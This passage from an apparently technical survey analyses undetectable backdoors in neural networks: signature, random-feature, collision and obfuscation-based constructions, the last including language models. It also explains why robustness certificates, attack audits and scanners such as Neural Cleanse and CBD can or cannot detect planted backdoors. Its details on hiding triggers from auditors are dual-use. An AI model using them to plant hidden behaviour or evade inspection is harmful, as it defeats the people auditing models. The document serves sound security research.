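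The key also gives the planter only a modest advantage. In an honest network of this kind, the average of the features is close to the input's length divided by √(2π), so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. For a refused input of length 1 and τ = 1, the highest threshold the paper considers, an outsider could get approval by adding about 2.3 to a single entry, while the planter, with θ = 1, needs a change of length 1.6. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch the construction to show that their approach doesn't depend on cosines. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* later used sparse PCA to hide backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers.

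### Making distant inputs collide

Both networks have a single hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also tamper with a random first layer, but they allow many trained layers after it, and their backdoor is statistically undetectable.

The key lets its holder find very different inputs that the model maps to nearly the same output. It does not help find similar inputs with very different outputs, so Snoogle could not use it to turn a refusal into an approval by changing a few digits. The key could still do harm in a system that compares outputs, such as one that recognises known images by checking whether the model's output for a new image is close to its output for a stored one. There, the holder could make a very different image count as a match.

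The construction covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

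Random matrices like A are a standard tool for compressing data because they roughly preserve the distances between data points. The limit on shrinking means that if two inputs end up close together, the first layer must already have brought them together. This limit rules out ordinary ReLU units but allows leaky ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The restriction to whole numbers is necessary for security. Because A has fewer rows than columns, anyone can use basic linear algebra to find a direction that A maps exactly to zero, but that direction will almost never consist of bounded whole numbers.

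The planter starts with the key, a list z of n random signs, +1 or −1. For an honest A, each entry of Az is typically of size √n. The planter wants all of them to be at most κ√n for some tiny κ. For each row, they draw a target value b from the normal distribution that ⟨a, z⟩ would honestly have, restricted to this narrow range. They then draw the row a from the normal distribution under the condition that ⟨a, z⟩ = b. They can do this by taking an honest row g and correcting it:

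a = g − ((⟨g, z⟩ − b)/n) · z

This moves all the weights in the row by the same amount, up or down depending on the signs in z. With n = 784, a typical shift is about 0.036, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

Since Az is nearly zero, A(x + z) is nearly Ax, and the later layers cannot amplify the difference much. Adding z changes each entry by only one step, which may be barely visible in an image, but the planter can add a multiple of z to move much further from x.

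The planting is almost impossible to detect because honestly sampled matrices also have sign vectors z that make every entry of Az small. There are 2ⁿ choices of z, and each makes all m entries small enough with probability about κ^m, ignoring constants. If κ is somewhat above 2^(−n/m), an honestly sampled matrix will very probably have many such vectors, so the planter's only advantage is knowing one of them.

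The two distributions still differ slightly, because a matrix with twice as many suitable sign vectors is twice as likely to come out of the planter's procedure, relative to honest sampling. If all matrices had the same number of suitable vectors, the distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little between matrices when m is large and n is much larger than m. This gives the bound of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, on the total variation distance. The distance cannot grow in the later layers, since both procedures train them the same way.

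This bound requires no unproved assumption, unlike the proof that the 2022 backdoors stay hidden. The lattice assumption is needed only to show that others cannot find collisions. If it holds, no efficient algorithm given A can find a nonzero list x of bounded whole numbers for which all entries of Ax are below 1/m^ε, for any fixed ε > 0.

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest difference in output that an outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference that the planter ever gets. They show that it is at least of order

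(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε))

where α and β are the smallest and largest factors by which the later layers can scale distances. The strength thus grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, it is about 10²⁷ if one ignores constants, ε and the later layers. Depth reduces it quickly, however. With a common setting of the leaky units, each layer can shrink distances by a factor of 100, so ten layers would bring the guarantee down to about 10⁷ and fourteen would eliminate it.

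The trainer can also use z to prove authorship of the model. Anyone given z can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros, and only the trainer should know such a z. Showing z would let others copy it, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the trainer knows z without revealing it.

### A test on pictures of clothes

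Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of ten types of clothing. They used 60,000 images for training and the other 10,000 for testing. The frozen first layer compressed the 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. The later layers could not compress any further without breaking the second constraint, so the network produced an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together, instead of the ten class scores an ordinary classifier would produce.

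A linear classifier that used these embeddings reached about 89% accuracy on the test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Bogdanov and colleagues then shifted the images towards grey to leave room for adding a multiple of z without exceeding the permitted pixel values. This lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot. They report that the planter can make the distance between an image and its altered version orders of magnitude smaller than the distances between other images of the same type, depending on how much undetectability the planter gives up.

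The theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. The ratio n/m is only about 3, so 2^(n/m) is about 8, while the denominator in the formula for the strength is above 400. The bound on the total variation distance is also weak, since √(m/n) is 0.57 even before the logarithmic factor. At a distance of 1, an auditor could always tell the models apart. By the counting argument, honest matrices of this size have sign vectors for which Az is about eight times smaller than usual. If the planter wants collisions that are orders of magnitude closer, an auditor with unlimited computing power could notice. Bogdanov and colleagues leave estimating the actual distance to future work. The experiment shows that a network under these constraints can learn something useful and that the collisions work, but it does not test whether the backdoor is hidden.

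Another experiment used three search methods to look for competing collisions in a single layer with n = 100. For m = 10, 20 and 30, the planted z gave Az a length between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of the three methods gave lengths between 0.03 and 0.13, which are several hundred million times larger. A standard test of normality found nothing unusual in any row of a planted matrix with m = 30.

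These planted values are again far smaller than untampered matrices would allow, so the statistical guarantee does not apply. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it plausible that efficient auditors still could not tell the difference. The planter cannot make κ arbitrarily small, though, because z would then stand out enough for LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, to recover it. In runs with n up to 50 and m three tenths of n, LLL failed to recover z as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3).

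### Hiding a trigger in scrambled code

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) takes a more general approach, using indistinguishability obfuscation, the standard form of program obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

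Scrambling a model does not hide a backdoor on its own, because an honest classifier and a backdoored one give different outputs on planted examples. The standard cryptographic solution uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long string. Suppose the planter adds a test to an honest model before scrambling it. The test checks whether the generator would turn a certain part of the input into a fixed string t, and changes the model's answer if so. If t is truly random and long enough, almost certainly no seed produces it, so the test never succeeds, the model behaves exactly as before, and the scrambling hides the addition. The planter then replaces t with the generator's output for a seed they chose. No efficient auditor can tell this string from a random one, but the planter can trigger the test by writing the seed into an input.

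The argument requires even the honest model to contain obfuscated circuits, which Bogdanov and colleagues object to. Whoever plants the backdoor is therefore safe from detection only with clients who already expect obfuscated models, and a client who refuses such models avoids the backdoor. Cryptographers believe, on well-founded assumptions, that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its constructions too inefficient for practical use.

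The table compares the constructions, including the signature check.

| Construction | Who cannot detect it | Assumption | Architecture | What the key produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Efficient auditors who can only send queries | One-way functions exist | Any classifier, with a verification circuit added | A nearby input with a label of the planter's choice |
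| Random Fourier Features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Efficient auditors who read all the weights | Lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers | One hidden layer of cosine units with frozen random weights | A nearby input with the opposite label |
| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Efficient auditors who read all the weights | Planted clique conjecture, through sparse PCA | One hidden layer of ReLU units with frozen random weights | A nearby input that the model approves |
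| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Any auditor who reads all the weights, except for a gap of order √(m/n) up to a logarithmic factor | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems to stop others finding collisions | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs | A distant input with nearly the same output |
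| Obfuscated circuits (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Efficient auditors who read all the weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation | Neural networks and language models whose honest versions also contain obfuscated circuits | A nearby input with a different output |

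## What undetectability implies for certification, and what it does not

The constructions in the table can fool different auditors, which matters a great deal for robustness claims. Goldwasser and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from theirs, calling undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying adversarial robustness.

The argument starts with an ideal training algorithm, one whose classifiers have no adversarial examples within a radius γ. Suppose these classifiers can be given an undetectable backdoor that works on every input by changing it by at most γ. Snoogle can then deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and it will pass any efficient robustness test the bank runs as often as a robust classifier would, up to a negligible difference. If the bank thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance that Snoogle had cheated,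 it should still think so after the model passes.

The undetectability argument works against any test that a model can pass without being robust. A model cannot get a sound certificate without being robust within the certified radius, because a planted adversarial example there would make the certificate false.

### Certificates as a test for backdoors

A certifier is an algorithm that takes a model and an input x and either accepts or gives no verdict. It is sound at radius γ if it accepts only when the model gives the same label to every point within γ of x. This must hold for every model, including one that an adversary designed with the certifier in mind. Goldwasser and colleagues do not work out what follows if a sound certifier accepts honestly trained models. The short proof here is not theirs, but it uses only their definitions.

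Suppose an efficient, sound certifier accepts with probability p when the model is honestly trained and the input is drawn from the data distribution. The auditor draws one input from that distribution, runs the certifier on the delivered model, and answers "honest" if the certifier accepts.

- If the model is honest, the certifier accepts with probability p.
- If the model has a backdoor that works on every input within γ, the certifier never accepts.

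The auditor therefore distinguishes backdoored models from honestly trained ones with advantage p, and white-box undetectability requires p to be negligible. So, for a given norm and radius, a training algorithm cannot have both a white-box undetectable backdoor on every input and efficient certificates for a noticeable share of inputs.

The auditor can distinguish honest from backdoored models much more reliably with more inputs. Suppose the certifier accepts 30% of inputs on a typical honest model. If the auditor tries twenty random inputs, the probability that the certifier accepts at least one is above 99.9% on that model, while on the backdoored model it will accept none. If the certifier is randomized and wrongly accepts with probability at most δ, the auditor's advantage from a single input is still at least p − δ.

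The proof also shows how the 2022 argument affects honest trainers. If their algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor at radius γ, their models may well be robust, but no efficient procedure can prove it for more than a negligible share of inputs. This applies to the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues, where the scrambling that hides the backdoor also makes the honest models impossible to certify at the backdoor's radius. A client who insists on certificates will therefore reject these models, whether or not they contain a backdoor.

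### How backdoors and certificates can coexist

The proof assumes that the backdoor works on every input, within the certified radius and in the certified norm. It does not apply if an attacker plants a backdoor that fails to meet even one of these conditions.

The simplest way around a certificate is to use input changes larger than the certified radius. A certificate for an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 does not rule out a planted example at distance 0.6, and a planter who knows which radius the client will check can design the backdoor to work outside it. The client is then protected only to the extent that larger changes are easier to notice or harder to make.

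A certificate in one norm implies a weaker one in others, which limits the freedom a planter gains by changing the norm. In an image with 3,072 brightness values, changing every value by at most ε gives an ℓ₂ change of at most ε√3,072, or about 55ε. An ℓ₂ certificate of radius 0.5 therefore covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.009, a little over two brightness steps. This rules out the image version of the signature backdoor, which changes values by one step. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 covers ℓ₂ changes only up to 0.031, so it does not cover large changes to a few pixels.

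The planter can also leave some inputs alone. The 2022 definition allows this, since the backdoor only has to work on a chosen set S. Let s be the share of ordinary inputs that belong to S. On the backdoored model, a sound certifier can accept at most the remaining share, 1 − s. Undetectability requires it to accept the same share on honest and backdoored models, up to a negligible difference, so

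p + s ≤ 1 + a negligible amount

If certificates cover 60% of loan profiles on honest models, Snoogle can offer its cleaning service to at most 40% of applicants without being detected. The bank can also protect itself against these applicants by running the certifier on every application. A cleaned profile x′ cannot have a certificate, because the original profile x lies within γ of it and has the other label. The bank could send all applications without certificates to a loan officer, though many of them would be innocent.

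Finally, a network can have both a backdoor and a valid robustness certificate if the backdoor does something the certificate does not address. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that the limits on stretching in their later layers also certify robustness, because a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. Their backdoor makes distant inputs collide, which does not violate this guarantee.

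### Which training algorithms the argument covers

Goldwasser and colleagues write that their reasoning holds for "any conceivable robust learning algorithm that may be developed in the future." Whether this is true depends on what the auditor can see.

It is true for auditors who can only send queries. The signature backdoor works for every efficient training procedure, however robust. Together with the proof above, this implies that if one-way functions exist, no efficient certifier that relies on queries alone can be sound and also accept more than a negligible share of inputs, at radius √(n + 1) on bit strings, for any efficiently trained model. Randomized smoothing uses only queries, but it doesn't contradict this result because it certifies the averaged model instead of the one Snoogle delivered.

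However, certifying robustness by queries alone was infeasible even without cryptography. An input of 1,000 bits has about 2.6 × 10²³ neighbours that differ from it in exactly ten bits. An auditor can query only a tiny fraction of them, and the model might give a different label at any of the others. The signature makes the model vulnerable near every input, at points that only the planter can find.

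For auditors who have the weights, the claim is false as a general statement. Consider an algorithm that returns linear classifiers, which approve x if ⟨w, x⟩ exceeds a threshold b. The ℓ₂ distance from x to the boundary is exactly

|⟨w, x⟩ − b| / ‖w‖

Anyone with a linear classifier's weights can compute an input's distance to the decision boundary, which gives an efficient and sound certifier. If 80% of inputs lie more than γ from the boundary of an honest model, the certifier can certify those inputs, and no white-box undetectable backdoor can work within γ on more than 20% of inputs. Linear classifiers are too weak for most tasks, but one counterexample is enough to disprove the general claim that undetectable backdoors make efficient certification impossible. For deep networks, the limit on backdoors depends on how many inputs a certifier can certify on an honestly trained model.

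The same reasoning helps against the signature backdoor. A bank that knows what share of inputs its certifier usually accepts will find that the certifier accepts none, without having to recognise the verification circuit.

The argument does not apply to the white-box constructions of 2022. These need networks with frozen random features, and the argument fails because the training procedures for those networks do not yield models that are robust at the backdoor's radius.

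### Anyone can attack the Fourier network

Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that an outsider can do better against the Random Fourier Features network than the planter does with the key. They give no proof or figures, but a short calculation supports the claim.

Each feature of this network is a cosine, φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). Take two inputs x and x′ at ℓ₂ distance r and average the product of their features over all honest draws of g and b. The result is

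E[φ(x)φ(x′)] = ½ exp(−2π²r²)

The factor exp(−2π²r²) is the Gaussian kernel that the method approximates, and it measures how similar the features of two inputs at distance r are. It is 1 at r = 0, 0.82 at r = 0.1, 0.29 at r = 0.25 and 0.007 at r = 0.5. At r = 2 it is about 5 × 10⁻³⁵, so the network's features for the two inputs are practically unrelated.

Suppose an outsider adds a vector v of length 2 in a random direction to an input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by 2π⟨g, v⟩, typically about two full turns, so the angle can end up almost anywhere on the circle. The weighted sum of the new features is then almost unrelated to the old sum, whatever the output weights are, and its sign is different about half the time. The chance that ten such attempts all leave the sign unchanged is about one in a thousand. The outsider needs only a few queries and no knowledge of the weights.

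The planter's key is always longer than 2. In the earlier examples with 10,000 entries, its length was 6.3 or 20, so the outsider's change is three to ten times smaller. The outsider can also change fewer entries. Changing a single entry by 2 should scramble the angles about as thoroughly, and the outsider has 10,000 entries to try. The planter has to change ten or a hundred entries by about 2 each.

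Goldwasser and colleagues compare planted changes of about d^ε with natural adversarial examples at about √d. The comparison is weaker for this network because √d is a general bound, and this network has adversarial examples at a constant distance, however large d is. The planter's remaining advantage is that the key works on the first attempt for practically every input, without any queries.

Rescaling the data does not help the planter. If the client multiplies all inputs by a constant before training, the lengths of the key and of the outsider's step change by the same factor. A key also has to be fairly long to stay hidden. At length 0.5, for example, the variance of the lists g in the direction of the key would be about 14% above normal, and with enough features an auditor could find that direction by standard spectral methods. An honest network is already vulnerable to changes as long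 as a hidden key has to be.

The theorem is still correct, since undetectability does not require honest models to be robust. The proof above implies that no efficient certifier can accept a noticeable share of inputs to these networks at the radius of the key. But there is little robustness to certify at that radius. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that random features are "not impervious to natural adversarial examples", though they cite evidence that such networks may resist attacks better than ordinary ones.

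Their ReLU construction is similar. In the earlier example, where the planter needed a change of length 1.6, an outsider who scales up the whole input needs only about 1.5. So neither of the two white-box constructions of 2022 starts from the ideal robust algorithm that the argument assumes. Obfuscation could in principle supply such an algorithm, which would train a robust network and then scramble it, but few clients would consider this natural training.

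### Robust features are not robust inputs

A certificate for the linear layer covers changes to the features, but an attacker changes the input. So although the Fourier backdoor survives even certifiably robust training of the output weights, this does not show that certified training fails against backdoors.

Let Φ(x) be the list of all m features, and let the weights w have length 1. The linear layer's label cannot change unless Φ(x) moves by at least the margin, |⟨w, Φ(x)⟩|, so the margin is a valid certificate for that layer. With m = 10,000, Φ(x) has length about √(m/2), or 71, so the margin can never be much above 71. The key turns Φ(x) into almost exactly −Φ(x), which is about 141 away. No training method could produce a linear layer that withstands this, because a linear layer gives Φ(x) and −Φ(x) the same label only if it ignores the features.

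A certificate for inputs must account for how much the first layer magnifies changes. A change of length r in the input moves the features by at most 2πσr, where σ is the largest factor by which the matrix of all the lists g can stretch a vector. For 10,000 input coordinates and 10,000 features, σ is about √10,000 + √10,000 = 200, so the first layer can magnify a change by a factor of up to about 1,257. Even a margin of 71 guarantees robustness only to input changes of length up to about 0.056.

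That certificate is sound for both honest and backdoored networks, but it does not expose the planter, because the shortest key in the example above is more than a hundred times as long as the largest change the certificate covers. The experiment with a robust linear layer therefore shows that certifying one part of a network is not enough, but it is not evidence against certificates for the whole network.

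### Tasks that no efficient algorithm learns robustly

The 2022 argument takes for granted that a robust training algorithm exists. For some tasks none does, at least not an efficient one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, consider four possible explanations for why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
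2. Finding one takes too much data.
3. Finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet.

They argue against the explanation that data is lacking by showing that, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, given unlimited time to compare candidates. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

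They then construct a task for which computation is the obstacle. They start from a normal distribution in d dimensions and choose a random lower-dimensional subspace. Within this subspace, they give the two classes distributions that lie far apart but match many of the normal distribution's moments, such as its mean and variance. Someone who knows the subspace can separate the classes robustly, but the usual statistics do not reveal where it is. They also add a coordinate that encodes the label. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate is accurate on ordinary data, but an attacker can erase the coordinate with a tiny change.

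The hardness result applies to the statistical query model, in which an algorithm sees only averages over the data, with limited precision. Bubeck and colleagues point out that most known learning algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this model. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn the task robustly, even if each answer is exponentially precise. Nearest-neighbour methods, which compare a new input directly with stored examples, do not fit the model. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for these methods too, but cannot prove it.

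A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaces the restricted model with a cryptographic assumption. The learner must tell truly random bit strings from the output of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, the product of two large primes, and outputs one bit for each. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the output, but nobody else can do so efficiently under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which says roughly that it is hard to tell squares from non-squares modulo N. As before, adding the coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy to learn if robustness is not required.

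They state that an efficient classifier exists that is robust to changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves. But their brief proof uses separate arguments for robustness and efficiency, and it isn't obvious that one classifier has both. The generator's strings begin with the seed, from which someone with the primes can recompute the rest. Flipped bits in the rest do little harm, but a flipped bit in the seed ruins the comparison with the recomputed string unless the classifier finds it by trial and error. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes the efficient classifier as correcting only a constant number of flipped bits. This limit matters little here, because the hardness of learning does not depend on it.

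On such tasks, every efficient trainer, even an honest one, delivers a vulnerable model. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so it cannot be much better than guessing either. The auditor has no robust model to compare with Snoogle's. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their result differs because it applies to every task, including those that honest trainers can learn robustly. The two lines of work are mathematically related, though, because Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem that hides the Fourier key, also yields tasks of the kind Bubeck and his co-authors constructed.

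### Certificates against limited attackers

A sound certificate rules out all adversarial examples, including those that no real attacker could find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) ask whether a weaker guarantee might be easier to obtain. They define it through a game in which an attacker receives a fresh input, may query the classifier, and wins by returning a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker wins much more often than some base rate.

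This differs sharply from ordinary robustness on their task with signed inputs. There, the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid, and only an attacker with unlimited time could forge a new valid signature. If all inputs shared one key pair, the learner would need the verification key as well as the examples, and only the holder of the signing key could generate examples. To avoid this, Garg and colleagues draw a new key pair for every input and attach the verification key to it. They protect this key with an error-correcting code, so an attacker would have to change a large part of the input to substitute another key.

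They also give a version for classifiers that cannot reject inputs. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, while unlimited ones succeed about half the time, which makes a two-label classifier useless against them. Conversely, they prove that any noticeable gap between the success rates of the two kinds of attacker requires computational hardness. One can use such a gap to construct logical formulas that almost certainly have solutions, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. This suggests that a backdoor that leaves a robust classifier vulnerable only to the planter must also rest on a hardness assumption.

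Garg and colleagues propose that researchers develop computational versions of certification, which might prove robustness at larger radii for existing models. Relying on such a certificate is risky when the model comes from an untrusted source. If Snoogle added the signature backdoor to a robust classifier, the bank could truthfully certify that the result is robust against every efficient attacker who lacks the signing key. But the attacker the bank is worried about is Snoogle, which has the key. In Garg and colleagues' task, by contrast, the signing keys belong to whoever produces the genuine inputs, and the trainer never needs them.

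A computational certificate for an untrusted model would therefore have to hold against attackers who know everything the trainer knows. The proof about certifiers then also applies to it. A planter can efficiently find a planted example for every input, so a certifier that is sound against planters can never accept a backdoored model. If it accepts honest models with noticeable probability, it distinguishes them from backdoored ones.

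## What attack-based audits and backdoor scanners can show

Most published robustness figures come from tests rather than certificates. In a robustness audit, the auditor attacks the model on test inputs and counts how often it fails. A backdoor scanner looks for signs of a planted trigger, a change to the input that sets off the backdoor.

### How a robustness audit works

The auditor measures accuracy on unaltered test images, then fixes a norm and a radius, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient, which shows how the model's loss would change if each brightness value rose slightly. It then moves every value by the full radius in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. If a step takes the image outside the radius, the attack moves it back to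 the nearest permitted image. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, but uses them directly to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the right one.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies these attacks and then AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of the four follow gradients, while the other, Square Attack, only queries the model. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that make the model less confident in the right class. Auditors usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both with and without the attacks. This is stricter than empirical robustness because images that the model gets wrong without any attack also count as failures.

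A careful auditor adds adaptive attacks, which an expert designs against one model after studying how it works. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, accepts results of adaptive attacks from outsiders. It lists the result of the strongest known attack next to AutoAttack's and flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

*VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 models from this leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but only 30 for ImageNet, which has larger images, at a radius of 4/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) copied some of the CIFAR-10 results in March 2026, including those for a network with 88.74% ordinary accuracy and 66.10% robust accuracy, and another with 93.69% and 63.89%. Its ten models are not the best on record, although *Auto-ART* describes them as the top ten. Carlini's *Initial Query*, a test prompt for language models, reproduces the leaderboard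 as it stood around 2024, with robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69% in the first two places. The leading model classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack broke it on about 22 of every 100 images.

### Why the audit misses a signature backdoor

If a planter added the signature backdoor to that leading model, planted examples would lie within 1/255 of every image, so the true robust accuracy at 8/255 would be zero. The audit would still report 71.07%.

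Near an ordinary image, the backdoored model gives exactly the same output as the honest one, so it also has the same gradient. An attack that follows this gradient may find the honest model's adversarial examples, but it reveals nothing about the signature. The verifier rejects a signature with 511 correct bits out of 512 just as it rejects a random string, so neither gradients nor changes in confidence can guide a search towards a valid signature. A careless ReLU version of the verifier might produce in-between values that an optimiser could exploit, but the protected circuits of Gerault and colleagues address that weakness.

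Random guessing is also extremely unlikely to trigger the backdoor. In Ed25519, the 512-bit scheme from the image experiment, fewer than one in 2²⁵⁰ random strings is a valid signature on a given message. An auditor who sent a trillion random queries a second for a century would send fewer than 2⁷², and the chance that any of them contained a valid signature would be below one in 10⁵³. More queries make the estimate of the honest model's robustness more precise, but the auditor needs to know the robustness of the backdoored model.

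Auditors also check for gradient masking, which makes a model look robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker. *Auto-ART* reports that its check recognised 11 of 12 known cases. The signature backdoor would not trigger such a check, because it leaves the honest model's gradients intact.

An adaptive attacker who has read the weights and understood the verifier still has to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor with an image. They could force the verifier's output to "accept" inside the network and watch the label change. That would be good evidence of tampering, but it would not produce an adversarial image, so the robust accuracy would stay at 71.07%. An auditor who looked only at that figure would miss the tampering.

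### What a passed audit is worth

A buyer can still learn something from a passed audit about attackers who lack the key. Anyone can check whether an attack has succeeded by measuring the change to the input and comparing the labels before and after. If some efficient attack succeeded noticeably more often on backdoored models than on honest ones, an auditor could use it to tell them apart, which would contradict undetectability. So efficient attackers without the key succeed no more often against a backdoored model than against an honest one, except for the small gap the definition allows. For the signature backdoor, this holds even for attackers who can read the weights.

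The audit therefore measures the model's robustness to attacks by outsiders, who lack the backdoor key, as well as it would for an honest model. Someone may still invent a better attack that works on both the backdoored and the honest model. If planted examples leak, outsiders may also learn to make their own, unless the backdoor is non-replicable, as the signature backdoor is.

None of this limits what someone who planted a backdoor can do. They could succeed on every image whether the model's robust accuracy is 71.07% or 90%.

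### How well scanners catch ordinary backdoors

Backdoor scanners look for signs of the backdoor itself. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to a given class, and does this for every class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the scanner reports a backdoor. This method suits attacks like BadNets, whose trigger is a small patch.

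In *CBD* (2023), Xiang, Xiong and Li tested several scanners on models with three kinds of trigger: a small square, a faint chessboard pattern and a pattern blended into the whole image. They trained 20 models for each kind of trigger on each of three image collections: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and SVHN (house numbers). The scanners included K-Arm, which reconstructs triggers, and MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored models from many examples. They also tested their own method, CBD, shown here in its most sensitive setting.

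| Scanner | Backdoored models caught, on average | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 67.8% | 20% on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, 40% on SVHN |
| K-Arm | 82.8% | 5% |
| MNTD | 35.6% | 5% |
| CBD | 88.9% | 0% on GTSRB and SVHN, 25% on CIFAR-10 |

For K-Arm and MNTD, the experimenters chose the thresholds that caught the most backdoors while flagging 5% of honest models, an advantage a real auditor would not have. Even so, the results show that scanning is worthwhile against someone who plants a backdoor by a standard method. But detection rates varied widely around the averages. Neural Cleanse caught all the chessboard triggers on house numbers but only 20% of the blended triggers on traffic signs.

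### A detector with a guarantee

The certificate from a certified backdoor detector (CBD) guarantees that the scanner will catch any backdoor whose trigger is small enough and still works when someone adds random noise to the image. The certificate covers the scanner's verdict and does not rule out adversarial examples.

The auditor takes one image from each class, makes many noisy copies and records which classes the model assigns to them. A model without a backdoor assigns most copies to the class of their original image, so no class dominates the average over all the images. A strong backdoor surrounds every triggered image with a region that the model assigns to the target class. If the trigger is small, that region extends close to the original images and contains many of their noisy copies. The auditor measures the average share of the most common class and compares it with the shares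 found in backdoor-free models of the same architecture, trained by the auditor on a small set of clean images.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this catches the backdoor whenever

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest ℓ₂ change that the trigger makes to the chosen images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the alarm threshold. π is the lowest probability, over the chosen images, that a triggered image is still classified as the target class after noise is added. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the guarantee covers triggers with Δ up to 1.53. If π drops to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.25, and if π is below s, there is no guarantee.

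They tested the guarantee on random triggers with ℓ₂ length at most 0.75, using 50 backdoored models for each image dataset. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% of the models, all of them covered by the guarantee, with a false alarm rate of 6%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the detector caught 72% of the models and the guarantee covered 40% of the models, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A separate theorem limits false alarms if the comparison models tend to have a more dominant class than honest models trained on more data.

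Cryptographic backdoors fall outside the guarantee because noise destroys the signature in a planted example, and the backdoored model then gives the same label as the honest model. The probability π is then usually close to zero for the planter's class, which makes the right-hand side of the condition negative. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector also misses WaNet, an attack that subtly warps each image in a different way. They point out that such triggers rarely survive noise, so an operator may be able to disable backdoors that the scanner misses.

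### Testing scanners against a sparse secret

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* combines a proof with tests of three scanners. The planter starts with a finished image classifier whose last layers are fully connected, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. They design one pattern that, when added to any image, moves the network's internal representation along a secret sparse direction. They then add a random multiple of that direction, plus ordinary random noise, to the incoming weights of each of some chosen units in the last layers. The added multiples carry the signal forward to the planter's chosen class.

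The proof depends on the noise because it compares the backdoored model with a reference model that has received the noise but not the secret direction. To tell the two apart, an auditor must solve sparse PCA, the same problem whose hardness hides the backdoor in the 2022 ReLU network. For a model with several layers, the proof replaces honest layers with backdoored ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the auditor's chance of success by an amount that tends to zero as the layers get wider, and the total change also tends to zero for any fixed number of layers. This guarantee is weaker than a negligible gap, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

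The reference model also has to be free of backdoors. If the original classifier prefers its chosen label by a clear margin on nearly all inputs, small enough noise leaves the labels on those inputs unchanged. In the experiments, the original and reference models agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that ordinary training does not produce such noise-added models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* argues that any sound detector must clear the reference model, because that model behaves like the clean original. This answers the objection for a detector that judges only a model's behaviour, but a buyer can also ask where the weights came from. If nobody honestly sells models with added noise, a test that rejects all of them causes no false alarms in practice. If the original model is public, the buyer can also compare the two files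 and see that someone has changed the weights.

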